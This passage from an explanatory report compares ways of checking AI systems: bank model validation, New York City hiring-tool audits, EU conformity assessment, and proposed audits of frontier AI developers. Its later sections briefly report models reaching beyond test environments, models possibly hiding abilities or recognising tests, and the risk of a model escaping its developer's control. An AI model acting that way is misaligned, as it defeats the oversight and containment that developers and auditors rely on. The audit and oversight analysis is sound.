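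The agencies excluded these systems as "novel and rapidly evolving", and they expect a bank's own governance to determine the controls. Stanley (2026) argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that the lack of definitive guidance does not remove a bank's obligation to deal with the risks.

In April the agencies also promised to issue, "in the near future", a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a 9 July note from the consultancy CRA, still described the request as planned, and it does not seem to have appeared by early December.

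Regulators have already begun asking about AI in routine examinations, according to a June Reuters report cited in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state regulators, which supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners.

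On 4 November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework with 16 components, aimed mainly at generative AI and agents. It creates no new requirements for banks. Examiners may classify a system by the consequences of failure rather than its technical sophistication. For example, the OCC says a simple program that can move money could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. Our letter-writing model also produces drafts, but they go to customers and contain legally required reasons, so the bank should expect examiners to ask about it.

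### Where language models strain the method

The bank could still try to validate the letter-writing model in the same way as the scoring model, but the first difficulty is deciding what a representative sample is. The scoring model takes a fixed set of inputs and returns a number, while a language model can take and return any text. *Model risk in the age of generative AI* (Xiao, 2026) reports that banks are rushing to understand the risks of such multi-purpose systems. If the bank checks three hundred refusal letters and finds no problems, it still has no evidence about how the model would answer complaints, should an officer start using it for that.

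Even for refusal letters, the results depend on how the validators sample. They can estimate the model's average performance across refusals by generating one letter for each of 300 refusals. Because the output is partly random, they could also generate 300 different letters for one refusal, but those would show only how the model performs for that applicant. The validators also have to agree on what counts as an error. A letter that gives a true but minor reason and leaves out the main one misleads the applicant, even though it contains no false statement.

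Conceptual soundness is even harder to assess. The bank can't see the technology company's training data or code, and even full access would not provide a list of inputs to question one by one. SR 26-2 suggests comparing a model with others when a theoretical review is impractical. The guidance doesn't cover language models, but a bank could still use this idea. It could have two companies' models write letters for the same refusals and compare the results. This would miss errors that both models make, so the bank should also include letters that officers wrote from a template in the comparison.

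Supervisors are still working on rules for suppliers. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026) announced a proposal from four federal agencies in September. The agencies have since allowed more time for comments, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026).

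Tests on unseen cases also depend on knowing what the model has seen. The lender knows which loans trained its scoring model, but a language model may have learned from much of the public internet, including published test questions and their answers. A supplier might truthfully report 95 per cent on a public test of credit law when the model had memorised some of the answers. The bank can write new questions or use its own unpublished refusals. But it has to send them to the supplier's computers to run the test, and if the contract lets the supplier train on customers' data, next year's model may have been trained on them.

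Finally, silent updates undo validation as well as making old letters hard to investigate. The 300 clean letters are evidence only about the version that wrote them, so strictly speaking the count returns to zero after an update. If checking one letter takes 12 minutes, checking 300 takes 60 hours. If the supplier updated its model every month, repeating the check would take more than a third of one validator's time, for one use of one model. Fixing the version by contract helps only until the supplier retires that version.

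The OCC acknowledges some of these problems in its framework. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, banks may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of their work to a system's randomness, its rate of change and their reliance on outside or continuously updated models. A bank could use this flexibility to test a fast-changing model more often, or as an excuse to test it less thoroughly because the results will soon be out of date.

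### Supervisors' doubts about the human in the loop

When a bank can't validate a language model properly, it can fall back on having a person read everything the model writes. *BoE told 'human-in-the-loop' model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that industry participants told the Bank of England in February that both traditional validation and human review were under strain as generative AI and agents moved into core processes. Firms have an interest in doubting human review, since reviewers are expensive.

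In May, executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, also questioned the human in the loop as a way to govern AI, and officials have less reason to exaggerate. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that they suggested it is more important for firms to retain overall accountability. Their remarks were not new rules, and the OCC still lists human review among its controls. Its framework allows banks to match the level of human involvement to factors such as a system's volume. The OCC prepared that framework with the help of AI and notes that a human reviewed, edited and approved it, which is a reasonable control for one short document.

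Officer review is a weaker control when a bank sends thousands of letters. Suppose the bank sends 4,000 refusal letters a month and officers catch 60 per cent of the wrong ones. If the model gets 2 per cent of letters wrong, 32 wrong letters still go out each month. If it gets 10 per cent wrong, 160 do. Every letter carries an officer's signature in both cases, so the bank can learn the error rate only by testing the model, or the letters after review. Making an executive accountable for the letters would not itself catch errors, but it would give someone with a budget a reason to pay for that test.

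## Outside assessors required by law: hiring audits and EU conformity assessment

A bank's validators work for the bank, and its customers rarely see their findings. Some laws require an outside check, published results, or both. In New York City, Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The EU's AI Act requires checks on far more than bias, but it lets most developers assess their own systems.

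### What Local Law 144 requires

Suppose our lender recruits loan officers in New York and rents software that scores their applications. The city's rules cover the software if the lender relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. The law would apply if the score counted for 40 per cent of the decision and a test and an interview for 30 per cent each, but not if all three counted equally.

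According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the law also covers tools that only screen applicants at an early stage, but not software that searches for people who have not yet applied. The employer that deploys the tool, not the developer, must ensure that it is audited. The developer may commission an audit for its customers, and the auditor may pool several employers' data. But an employer can rely on a pooled audit only if it contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time.

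An auditor is not independent if it has ever helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, or if, during the audit, it works for the employer or the developer or has a material financial interest in either. Because the employment and financial restrictions apply only during the audit, someone who left the developer last month and was never involved with the tool could apparently qualify. The city does not approve auditors or keep a list of them, whereas certifiers of AI management systems have a standard to follow, ISO/IEC 42006.

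The employer must publish a summary of the latest audit, including the number of applicants in each group, each group's results, the source of the data and the date the employer began using the tool. It must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. DCWP enforces these duties, with penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. It refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

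### The impact ratio

The main statistic the audit has to report is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group with the highest rate. Say 500 men and 500 women apply for jobs at our lender, and the tool advances 200 of the men (40 per cent) and 140 of the women (28 per cent). The impact ratio for women is 0.28 / 0.40 = 0.70.

The lender's ratio of 0.70 is below 0.80, the customary "four-fifths" threshold in US employment practice. A ratio below the threshold suggests that a hiring method may be harming a group, but the threshold is a rule of thumb, not the legal test for discrimination. Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum ratio, so the lender could publish its figure and keep using the tool, although a rejected applicant might cite the figure in a lawsuit under another law.

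The lender could reach 0.80 by advancing 20 more women or 25 fewer men, but the second option would not help any women.

The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool picks people who can do the job. A tool that chose applicants at random would score close to 1. The law only requires auditors to compare groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. It doesn't require comparisons by age or disability, so a tool that rejected every applicant with a disability could have perfect ratios.

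For tools that give scores, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 260 of 500 men and 240 of 500 women do. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.92, which is close to parity. If the employer then interviews only the 100 highest scorers, and 70 of them are men, the ratio of interview rates is 0.43, which the published audit would not show.

Missing data can matter as much as the choice of statistic. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, examined 116 audits published up to November 2024 and found that 83 per cent lacked the race or sex of some applicants. They calculated how far the missing people could move each ratio. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* applicants did not state their group, the group's true selection rate lies between

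s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x).

Suppose the tool advanced 180 of 500 women, or 36 per cent, and 40 per cent of men, giving a published ratio of 0.90. If another 125 applicants did not state their sex, the true ratio could be as low as 0.72, if all 125 were women and the tool rejected them all, or as high as 1.22, if all were women and it advanced them all. Gerchick and colleagues found that 70 per cent of the ratios could fall below 0.80 under the extreme assumption behind the lower figure, and 28 per cent if the missing applicants were distributed like the known ones. The city does not let auditors use software to guess applicants' missing race or sex.

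When an employer has too little data of its own, the auditor may use test data, and the city has set no requirements for that data. Some auditors invented applicants and gave them scores from a random number generator. Random scores come out about the same for every group, so such an audit would find little bias no matter how biased the real tool was.

### What researchers found on employers' websites

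In the autumn of 2023, a few months after enforcement began, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that they checked 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used a tool that the law covers, while others may have sent the notice by email or put the audit where the students did not find it. The researchers call these cases "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one. The sample was also mostly employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

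Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that the students found were below 0.80. Gerchick and colleagues examined a larger, later collection and found at least one ratio below 0.80 in 53 per cent of audits. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a single audit can contain more than 20 ratios. If each of 20 ratios had a 2.3 per cent chance of being below 0.80, as in the first study, and the ratios were independent, about 38 per cent of audits would contain at least one such ratio.

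Employers with bad results may also keep them private. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. One employer took down an audit with ratios below 0.80 before the students began their search, though the employer may have stopped using the tool. An employer's lawyers could reasonably advise against posting bad results, because a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more than the maximum fine, which *Null Compliance* puts at $547,500 a year.

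Published audits can mislead too. Gerchick and colleagues describe an auditor that said tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants. They found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool.

### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. It called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and 75 per cent of those about hiring tools never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer instead, as Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report. (They write for DCI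 Consulting, which sells these audits and benefits if employers fear enforcement.)

DCWP had also reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. All 32 had published an audit, so they were making some effort to comply. The comparison does not show how many other employers failed to publish a required one.

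In June 2025, the agency's commissioner had warned the city council that DCWP was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for this (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). Mayuga added that the agency had not received a significant number of complaints, which is weak evidence of compliance if most calls are misrouted.

DCWP accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year and ask for demonstrations of tools. But it declined to investigate why it receives so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has complained about.

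The agency has since gained a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement, a larger budget and a new research and analytics division, according to the law firm WilmerHale's November alert, *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The firm advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

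### Why there are so few audits

The law's narrow scope is one likely cause. An employer that gives the tool's score the same weight as an interview needs no audit, even if the score determines who gets rejected in close cases. Gerchick and colleagues cite research that traces this narrow scope partly to industry lobbying. If the scope is the main cause, most employers without an audit are obeying the law, and stricter enforcement would produce few additional audits.

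Another problem is that employers decide for themselves whether their tools fit the definition. The lender could tell DCWP that the score counts for a third even if its recruiters rarely look at anything else, and it doesn't have to file its reasoning anywhere. Of the 26 employers who replied to the Cornell researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and some may have been right. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool fell outside the law.

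Relying on complaints for enforcement makes both problems harder to detect. DCWP asks complainants to name the tool and explain the suspected violation. Applicants usually learn about the tool from the employer's notice, so an employer that gives no notice is less likely to face a complaint. *Null Compliance* states that the law gives the agency no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the agency can act without a complaint and rarely does.

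Each cause needs a different remedy. A broader definition would cover more tools, and requiring employers to file their reasons for excluding themselves would expose those that do so wrongly. Inspections would catch employers that ignore the law. Gerchick and colleagues also recommend a central public collection of audits, so that job seekers would at least not have to search for them.

None of this would improve the audits themselves. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino built software to automate these audits, but *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) still lists the reliability of the data and the impact ratio itself among the problems.

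### Conformity assessment in the EU

The AI Act puts the main duty on the developer, who must complete a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on the market. This is a procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data, technical documentation, logging, information for deployers, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The developer then signs an EU declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, which is also used on toys and electrical goods.

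Article 43 of the Act determines who carries out the assessment.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Tools for hiring, credit scoring, education and most other listed uses | The developer |
| Biometric systems whose developer has fully applied harmonised standards | The developer or a notified body, as the developer chooses |
| Biometric systems for which such standards are missing or only partly applied | A notified body |
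| AI in products such as medical devices | Whoever must assess the product under its own safety law, often a notified body |

Our lender would therefore assess its own scoring model. It would check its quality management system against Article 17 and its technical documentation against the Act's requirements. It would also confirm that its design process and its plan for monitoring the model after launch match that documentation. No outsider has to see any of this before launch, although authorities can demand the documents later.

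A notified body is an organisation that an EU country has designated to assess products or systems before they go on sale. It must be independent of the developer and may not advise on the systems it assesses. Under Annex VII of the Act, it examines the developer's quality management system and technical documentation, and it can see the training and test data. If the developer's tests do not satisfy it, the notified body can run its own. It can also demand access to the model's parameters (the numbers learned in training), but only after other ways of checking have proved insufficient. After approval, it audits the quality management system periodically.

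This is much more access than Local Law 144 guarantees an auditor in New York. But *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* criticises the Act for giving little guidance on how to carry out such audits, including where in a system to conduct them and which qualities to evaluate.

### Harmonised standards and the shortage of them

A harmonised standard turns a general legal requirement into technical detail. For instance, the Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy", and a standard can set out how to choose a measure of accuracy and test the system against it. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies, mainly CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a developer that follows it gets a presumption of conformity. Authorities assume that the system meets the requirements the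 standard covers, unless there is evidence that it doesn't. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not by itself give a developer this presumption.

The Commission requested the AI standards in 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, but the standards bodies missed that date. In October 2025, prEN 18286 on quality management became their first draft to reach public consultation. The delay contributed to the 2026 postponement of the high-risk duties.

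When there is no standard to follow, the developer of a hiring tool may still assess its own product, but has to work out what "appropriate" accuracy means without an agreed method. In the same situation, the developer of a face recognition system must have a notified body do the assessment, unless the Commission has issued substitute specifications and the developer applies them.

Notified bodies could be scarce too. A country can't appoint any until it has set up an authority to designate and supervise them, and national authorities have been late as well. A developer that needs a notified body should look in NANDO, the Commission's public database, and check that the body's designation covers the AI Act, because a body designated only for lifts or medical devices can't assess a face recognition system.

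### The same hiring tool in New York and the EU

If our lender used the same hiring software in New York and Dublin, the two laws would require almost opposite checks.

| | New York City | EU, from 2 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must arrange the check | The employer | The developer |
| Who carries it out | An independent auditor | The developer |
| What it covers | Outcomes by sex and race | Data, accuracy, logging, oversight, security and more |
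| Pass mark | None | The Act's requirements, mostly without numerical limits |
| When | Every year | Before launch and after any substantial modification |
| What the public sees | Selection or scoring rates and impact ratios | An entry in an EU database, without the test report |

The EU's approach is more likely to find problems that no ratio by race or sex would reveal. The developer has the code, the training data and engineers who understand both. It could run the same CV through the tool with and without a two-year gap for illness and see whether the score drops. An outside auditor in New York may have only a spreadsheet of results, because the employer who hired the auditor often has no access to the developer's system either.

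EU law also makes it harder to avoid the rules by redefining a tool's role. Developers can argue that a system on the Act's high-risk list does not pose a significant risk, but they must document their reasons and show them to authorities on request. The exception does not cover systems that profile individuals, which include most software for scoring applicants.

However, the developer would also decide whether the drop in the score was serious enough to delay a launch. Bank regulators warned about this conflict of interest in their 2011 guidance, and a validator in another department is at least less exposed to it. Ghanem and Al-Bander give self-review the lowest grade on their scale for who controls the auditor. Most outside audits of algorithms score higher but miss the top grade because the company under audit pays for them. The top grade requires that someone else appoint and pay the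 auditor, and that the auditor have enforceable rights of access. A notified body has that access, but the developer chooses and pays it.

New York's law is better at letting outsiders check the result. The ratio is crude, but anyone can recalculate it from the published counts, compare it with last year's and ask why a group is missing. Gerchick and colleagues found the random test scores and the missing data only because employers had to publish results. Under the EU's law, an applicant in Dublin could not look up how women fared under the tool, and a researcher could not collect 116 self-assessments and look for weak ones. It is too early to compare how well the two laws work, because the EU's duties for hiring tools have not started.

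The two approaches could be combined. An EU developer could carry out the broad assessment, while an outsider repeated the most important tests and published the results by group. According to the Act's recitals, legislators limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase", partly because professional certifiers had little experience with this kind of risk. The Commission can later move towards a combined approach by requiring notified bodies to assess systems used for hiring, credit scoring and the other listed purposes, but it must first consider whether there are enough of these bodies to do the work.

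## External audits of frontier AI developers

The EU's conformity assessment suits a system with a defined purpose, such as scoring job applicants. The language model that drafts our lender's letters has no single purpose, and the company that built it may be a frontier developer, one of the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. People worry more about these models contributing to disasters, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon, than about wrong letters. No customer can test for that risk on its own, so under several proposals outsiders would examine the developer itself.

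### Why a test of one model is not enough

If an outside laboratory sends the technology company's model 3,000 requests for help with a biological weapon and the model refuses them all, it probably helps with fewer than one in 1,000 such requests, by the same arithmetic as for the lender's 300 clean applications. But the result applies only to the version that customers use, with its safeguards switched on. The company's own researchers may work with a version that has fewer safeguards, and thieves could remove the safeguards from a stolen copy. The head of product may also be free to launch the next model even if it fails the same test.

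*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal by Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors, uses the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole company by one of its parts. Under the proposal, auditors would examine software, computing hardware and governance together. They would cover deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. In each area, they would check whether the company's claims are true and whether its practices meet its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

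Models can also do harm before any customer uses them. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

Several co-authors work for organisations, including Apollo Research and UL Solutions, that evaluate AI or sell assurance and could gain if audits became compulsory. The proposal nevertheless openly describes what auditors cannot yet do.

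### Four levels of assurance

An audit report is hard to use if readers can't tell how much the auditor took on trust. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What the auditors do | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examine particular systems, relying heavily on information from the company | Yes, this is the best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | Assess risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
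| AAL-3 | Take still less on trust and examine a wider range of systems, processes and risks | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | Verify enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet |

The proposal recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI. Auditors should get more access at higher levels, which may include the model's internal workings, the training process, governance records, interviews with staff and figures on how the company allocates its computing power. The computing figures are useful because a large block of unexplained computing time could reveal a training run the company hadn't disclosed.

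A developer's monitoring software might raise 1,000 serious alerts in a year about staff's use of an unreleased model, of which the company mishandles 40. If the company chooses 75 alerts to show the auditor, it could leave out all 40, but if the auditor draws 75 at random, there is about a 96 per cent chance that at least one is a mishandled alert. Even then, the auditor is assuming that the list of 1,000 is complete. To rule out that someone deleted the worst alerts first, the auditor would need independent evidence from the monitoring system itself. This check belongs at the top of the scale, where the methods don't exist yet.

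The conclusions also go out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and proposes that each one state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when they no longer do. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters such as governance periodically, return after a new release or a serious incident, and use automated checks for things that change daily. An update would invalidate part of the audit, as it did the evidence from our lender's 300 clean letters, but the company would have to tell customers that this had happened.

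### Payment, auditor-shopping and job moves

A developer can ask several audit firms what they would examine, then hire one that would leave out the developer's internal use of its AI systems. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement. If every contract had to cover internal use, a developer would gain less from shopping around, although it could still choose the firm reputed to be the most lenient.

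They also want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and want cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. An evaluator who hopes to work for the developer next year has a reason to be lenient. Cooling-off periods would shrink the pool of auditors, because many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them.

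The proposal is less definite about who should pay the auditors. It calls for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company, since an auditor who depends on a client's fees may be reluctant to risk losing the client. A regulator could, for example, collect a fee from every large developer and appoint the auditors itself. Ghanem and Al-Bander give their highest grade only to arrangements of this kind.

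Policymakers would also create an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US body that oversees the accountants of listed companies. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, so a firm that was lenient with one developer would risk losing all its clients.

### The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino, the accord calls for companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control.

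- **Internal controls** monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. The company should also ensure that its models don't hack into or access other systems in unintended ways.
- **An internal team** checks that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
- **An independent external auditor or evaluator** assesses whether the controls are working.
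- **An independent committee of the board** receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

For example, a developer might run software meant to keep a model off the internet during a test. The engineers who run it provide the internal control. The internal team could check it by trying to get a harmless program out, and the external auditor could repeat the attempt with a method the company hadn't seen. If a gap the team found in March was still open in June, the board committee could ask why.

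The arrangement resembles the Three Lines Model that our lender uses, except that one internal team does the work the lender divides between validators and internal auditors. Reporting directly to the board is a strength, because a product manager who wants to launch on time cannot easily suppress a report the board already has.

The Accord is voluntary and creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a formal version of industry self-regulation with a vague reference to future laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start". The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which may eventually fill some of the gaps.

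Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord does not define who is qualified to be an external auditor, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire a firm that helped design its controls, ask it to examine only a few of them, and still say it had kept its promise, as could a developer that gave a demanding outside auditor full access to the company.

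Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from a rule that assessors must be accredited. That is a reason to scrutinize the proposed remedy, but the gap exists regardless, and NIST's framework has the same one. Some of Desai's other suggestions would help customers no matter who did the assessment, such as having reports state who carried it out, what they examined and what they left out. Desai also concedes that assurance firms and technical evaluators each lack skills the other has, so accreditation alone would not show that a firm can test a frontier model.

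### What the draft Great American AI Act would require

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft from June by a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives, proposes that the government license "independent verification organizations" to audit large frontier developers. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year and it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

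To get a licence, an organisation would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its methods to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce. The centre would have to revoke the licence if technical progress made those methods obsolete. Licensing would go further than the accreditation of ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers, because the government would examine how the auditor assesses a developer's handling of catastrophic risk, not only how it audits procedures.

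Each large developer would need an audit within a year of the Act becoming law and every six months after that. (One clause refers to audits every 12 months, presumably left over from an earlier version.) The developer would have to give the auditor timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. It could impose only narrow security rules to protect trade secrets, and the auditor would have to describe any material limit on scope or access in the report, so the government would learn if, for example, a company refused to let the auditor interview its security staff.

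The auditor would also have to tell the centre within seven days if, between audits, a new capability showed that an earlier favourable finding no longer held. The developer would then have another seven days to respond, and its response would have to include the auditor's signed opinion on whether the planned action was adequate.

The auditor would judge whether the developer complies with the rules and whether it reduces catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The draft defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in certain ways, which include helping with a weapon of mass destruction and escaping its developer's control. The risk is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it, given the likelihood and size of both.

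This test is very hard to apply. Two competent auditors could agree on every fact about a model and still reach opposite conclusions because one expects it to speed up cancer research and the other doesn't. The people who benefit may also not be those who bear the risk. The definition covers only disasters, so a developer could pass even if its model gave thousands of loan applicants false reasons for rejecting them.

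The lender in our example wouldn't see the audit report. Reports would go to the centre and any state attorney general who asked for them, and would be exempt from freedom of information requests. The public would get periodic summaries that combine findings across audits. Restricting access protects trade secrets but prevents the kind of outside scrutiny that exposed random test scores in New York's hiring audits.

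A developer that refused access could pay up to $1 million for each day of the violation, or $365 million over a year. That would threaten a company with $500 million in annual revenue but is less than 1 per cent of revenue for one with $50 billion.

Auditors would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless someone proved wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The immunity might attract firms that would otherwise fear ruin from a single disaster. It would also remove one reason for auditors to be careful, leaving the threat of losing their licence as the main one. Each developer would still choose its own licensed auditor. The draft lets the centre charge developers fees to cover its own costs, so Congress could fairly easily extend the fees to pay for auditors whom the centre appoints.

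### The status of the draft

Obernolte released the draft to gather comments before introducing a bill, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). On 23 July, he introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which would also require independent audits and vary the duties with the developer's size, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports. OpenAI, a leading developer, supports requiring independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

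Legislative progress has been slow. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that on 24 August one congressman was still pushing for a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September and wanted to add rules on containing models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September. In late October people were still debating rival versions, including a leaked draft from Anthropic.

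Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight under the FRONTIER Act would begin too late because the Act lacks truly independent verification and records made at the time of events. The June draft has a similar weakness. It requires developers and auditors to keep audit reports and supporting material for five years, but its audit rules don't specify which logs developers must create. If a developer kept poor logs, even an auditor with full access would have little to examine.

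### What California, New York and the EU require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. As passed in 2025, it does not require an outside audit. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including their approach to using third parties to assess that risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none could arguably comply by saying so.

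New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027, follows a similar approach after amendments. It relies on published frameworks and incident reports rather than compulsory audits.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to requiring an outside check. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show compliance with the AI Act's binding duties for models that pose "systemic risk". Developers that sign the safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test such models, in addition to their own tests. This testing covers the models and is not an audit of the company. Developers can skip it if the model is no riskier than one that has already gone through the process, or if they searched for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. The second exception may matter for as long as evaluators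 are scarce.

| Scheme | Legal force | Outside check | Who sees the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Binding | None required | The public, through the developer's own account |
| New York, RAISE Act | Binding from 1 January 2027 | None required | The public, through the developer's own account |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to meet binding duties | Tests of the riskiest models, with exceptions | Mainly the European Commission |
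| White House Accord | None | An auditor or evaluator of the company's controls | The board committee |
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Not law | A licensed auditor of the company, twice a year | The government, with combined summaries for the public |

A federal law could weaken state rules while strengthening audits. The June draft would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, although they could still regulate how people use them. A safety group complained that the draft does too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The audit rules would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, which would leave time for about five audits of each developer.

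OpenAI has instead proposed building on state law. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes OpenAI's plan as "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought the leaked Anthropic bill was not clearly better than no bill because it would have displaced so much state law.

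### Voluntary testing by the US government

A developer may also let the government test a model before release. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary review for the models it covers, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Government testers may have information about weapons that private auditors are not allowed to see, so they could find dangers those auditors would miss.

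Outsiders know neither the criteria nor the conclusion of this review, so it is not an audit in the sense used for the other schemes. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups asked the president to publish the framework behind the review, which was then confidential. The groups, which range from Americans for Prosperity to Public Citizen, accept that some parts of the framework may have to stay secret, but argue that the government should disclose its standards and structure. They also argue that a process known only to the largest companies puts smaller developers at a disadvantage.

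If the technology company tells our lender that the government has reviewed its model, the lender should ask which version the government tested, which risks it tested for and what it found, though the company might not be free to answer.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR, a US non-profit that studies the capabilities and risks of AI models, has published several reviews of a developer's safety claims. Its October 2026 review shows what an outsider can and cannot learn from a developer's own account.

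Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers three threats: misaligned models, the automation of research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. A model is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developer did not intend. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the report is 186 pages long, and the part on misalignment has the most formal argument.

Anthropic gave several reasons for thinking the risk from misalignment was low. Its models probably could not do much serious harm without anyone noticing. They were also unlikely to be severely misaligned in ways the company had missed. If they were, monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm. The report acknowledges weaknesses in this argument. Models might be better at hiding their abilities than Anthropic believed, dangerous abilities might appear suddenly in larger models,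 and models might recognise tests more often than anyone realised.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. They could read passages that the public could not and judge whether the reasoning held together, but they had no independent evidence to check whether Anthropic's systems worked as the report described.

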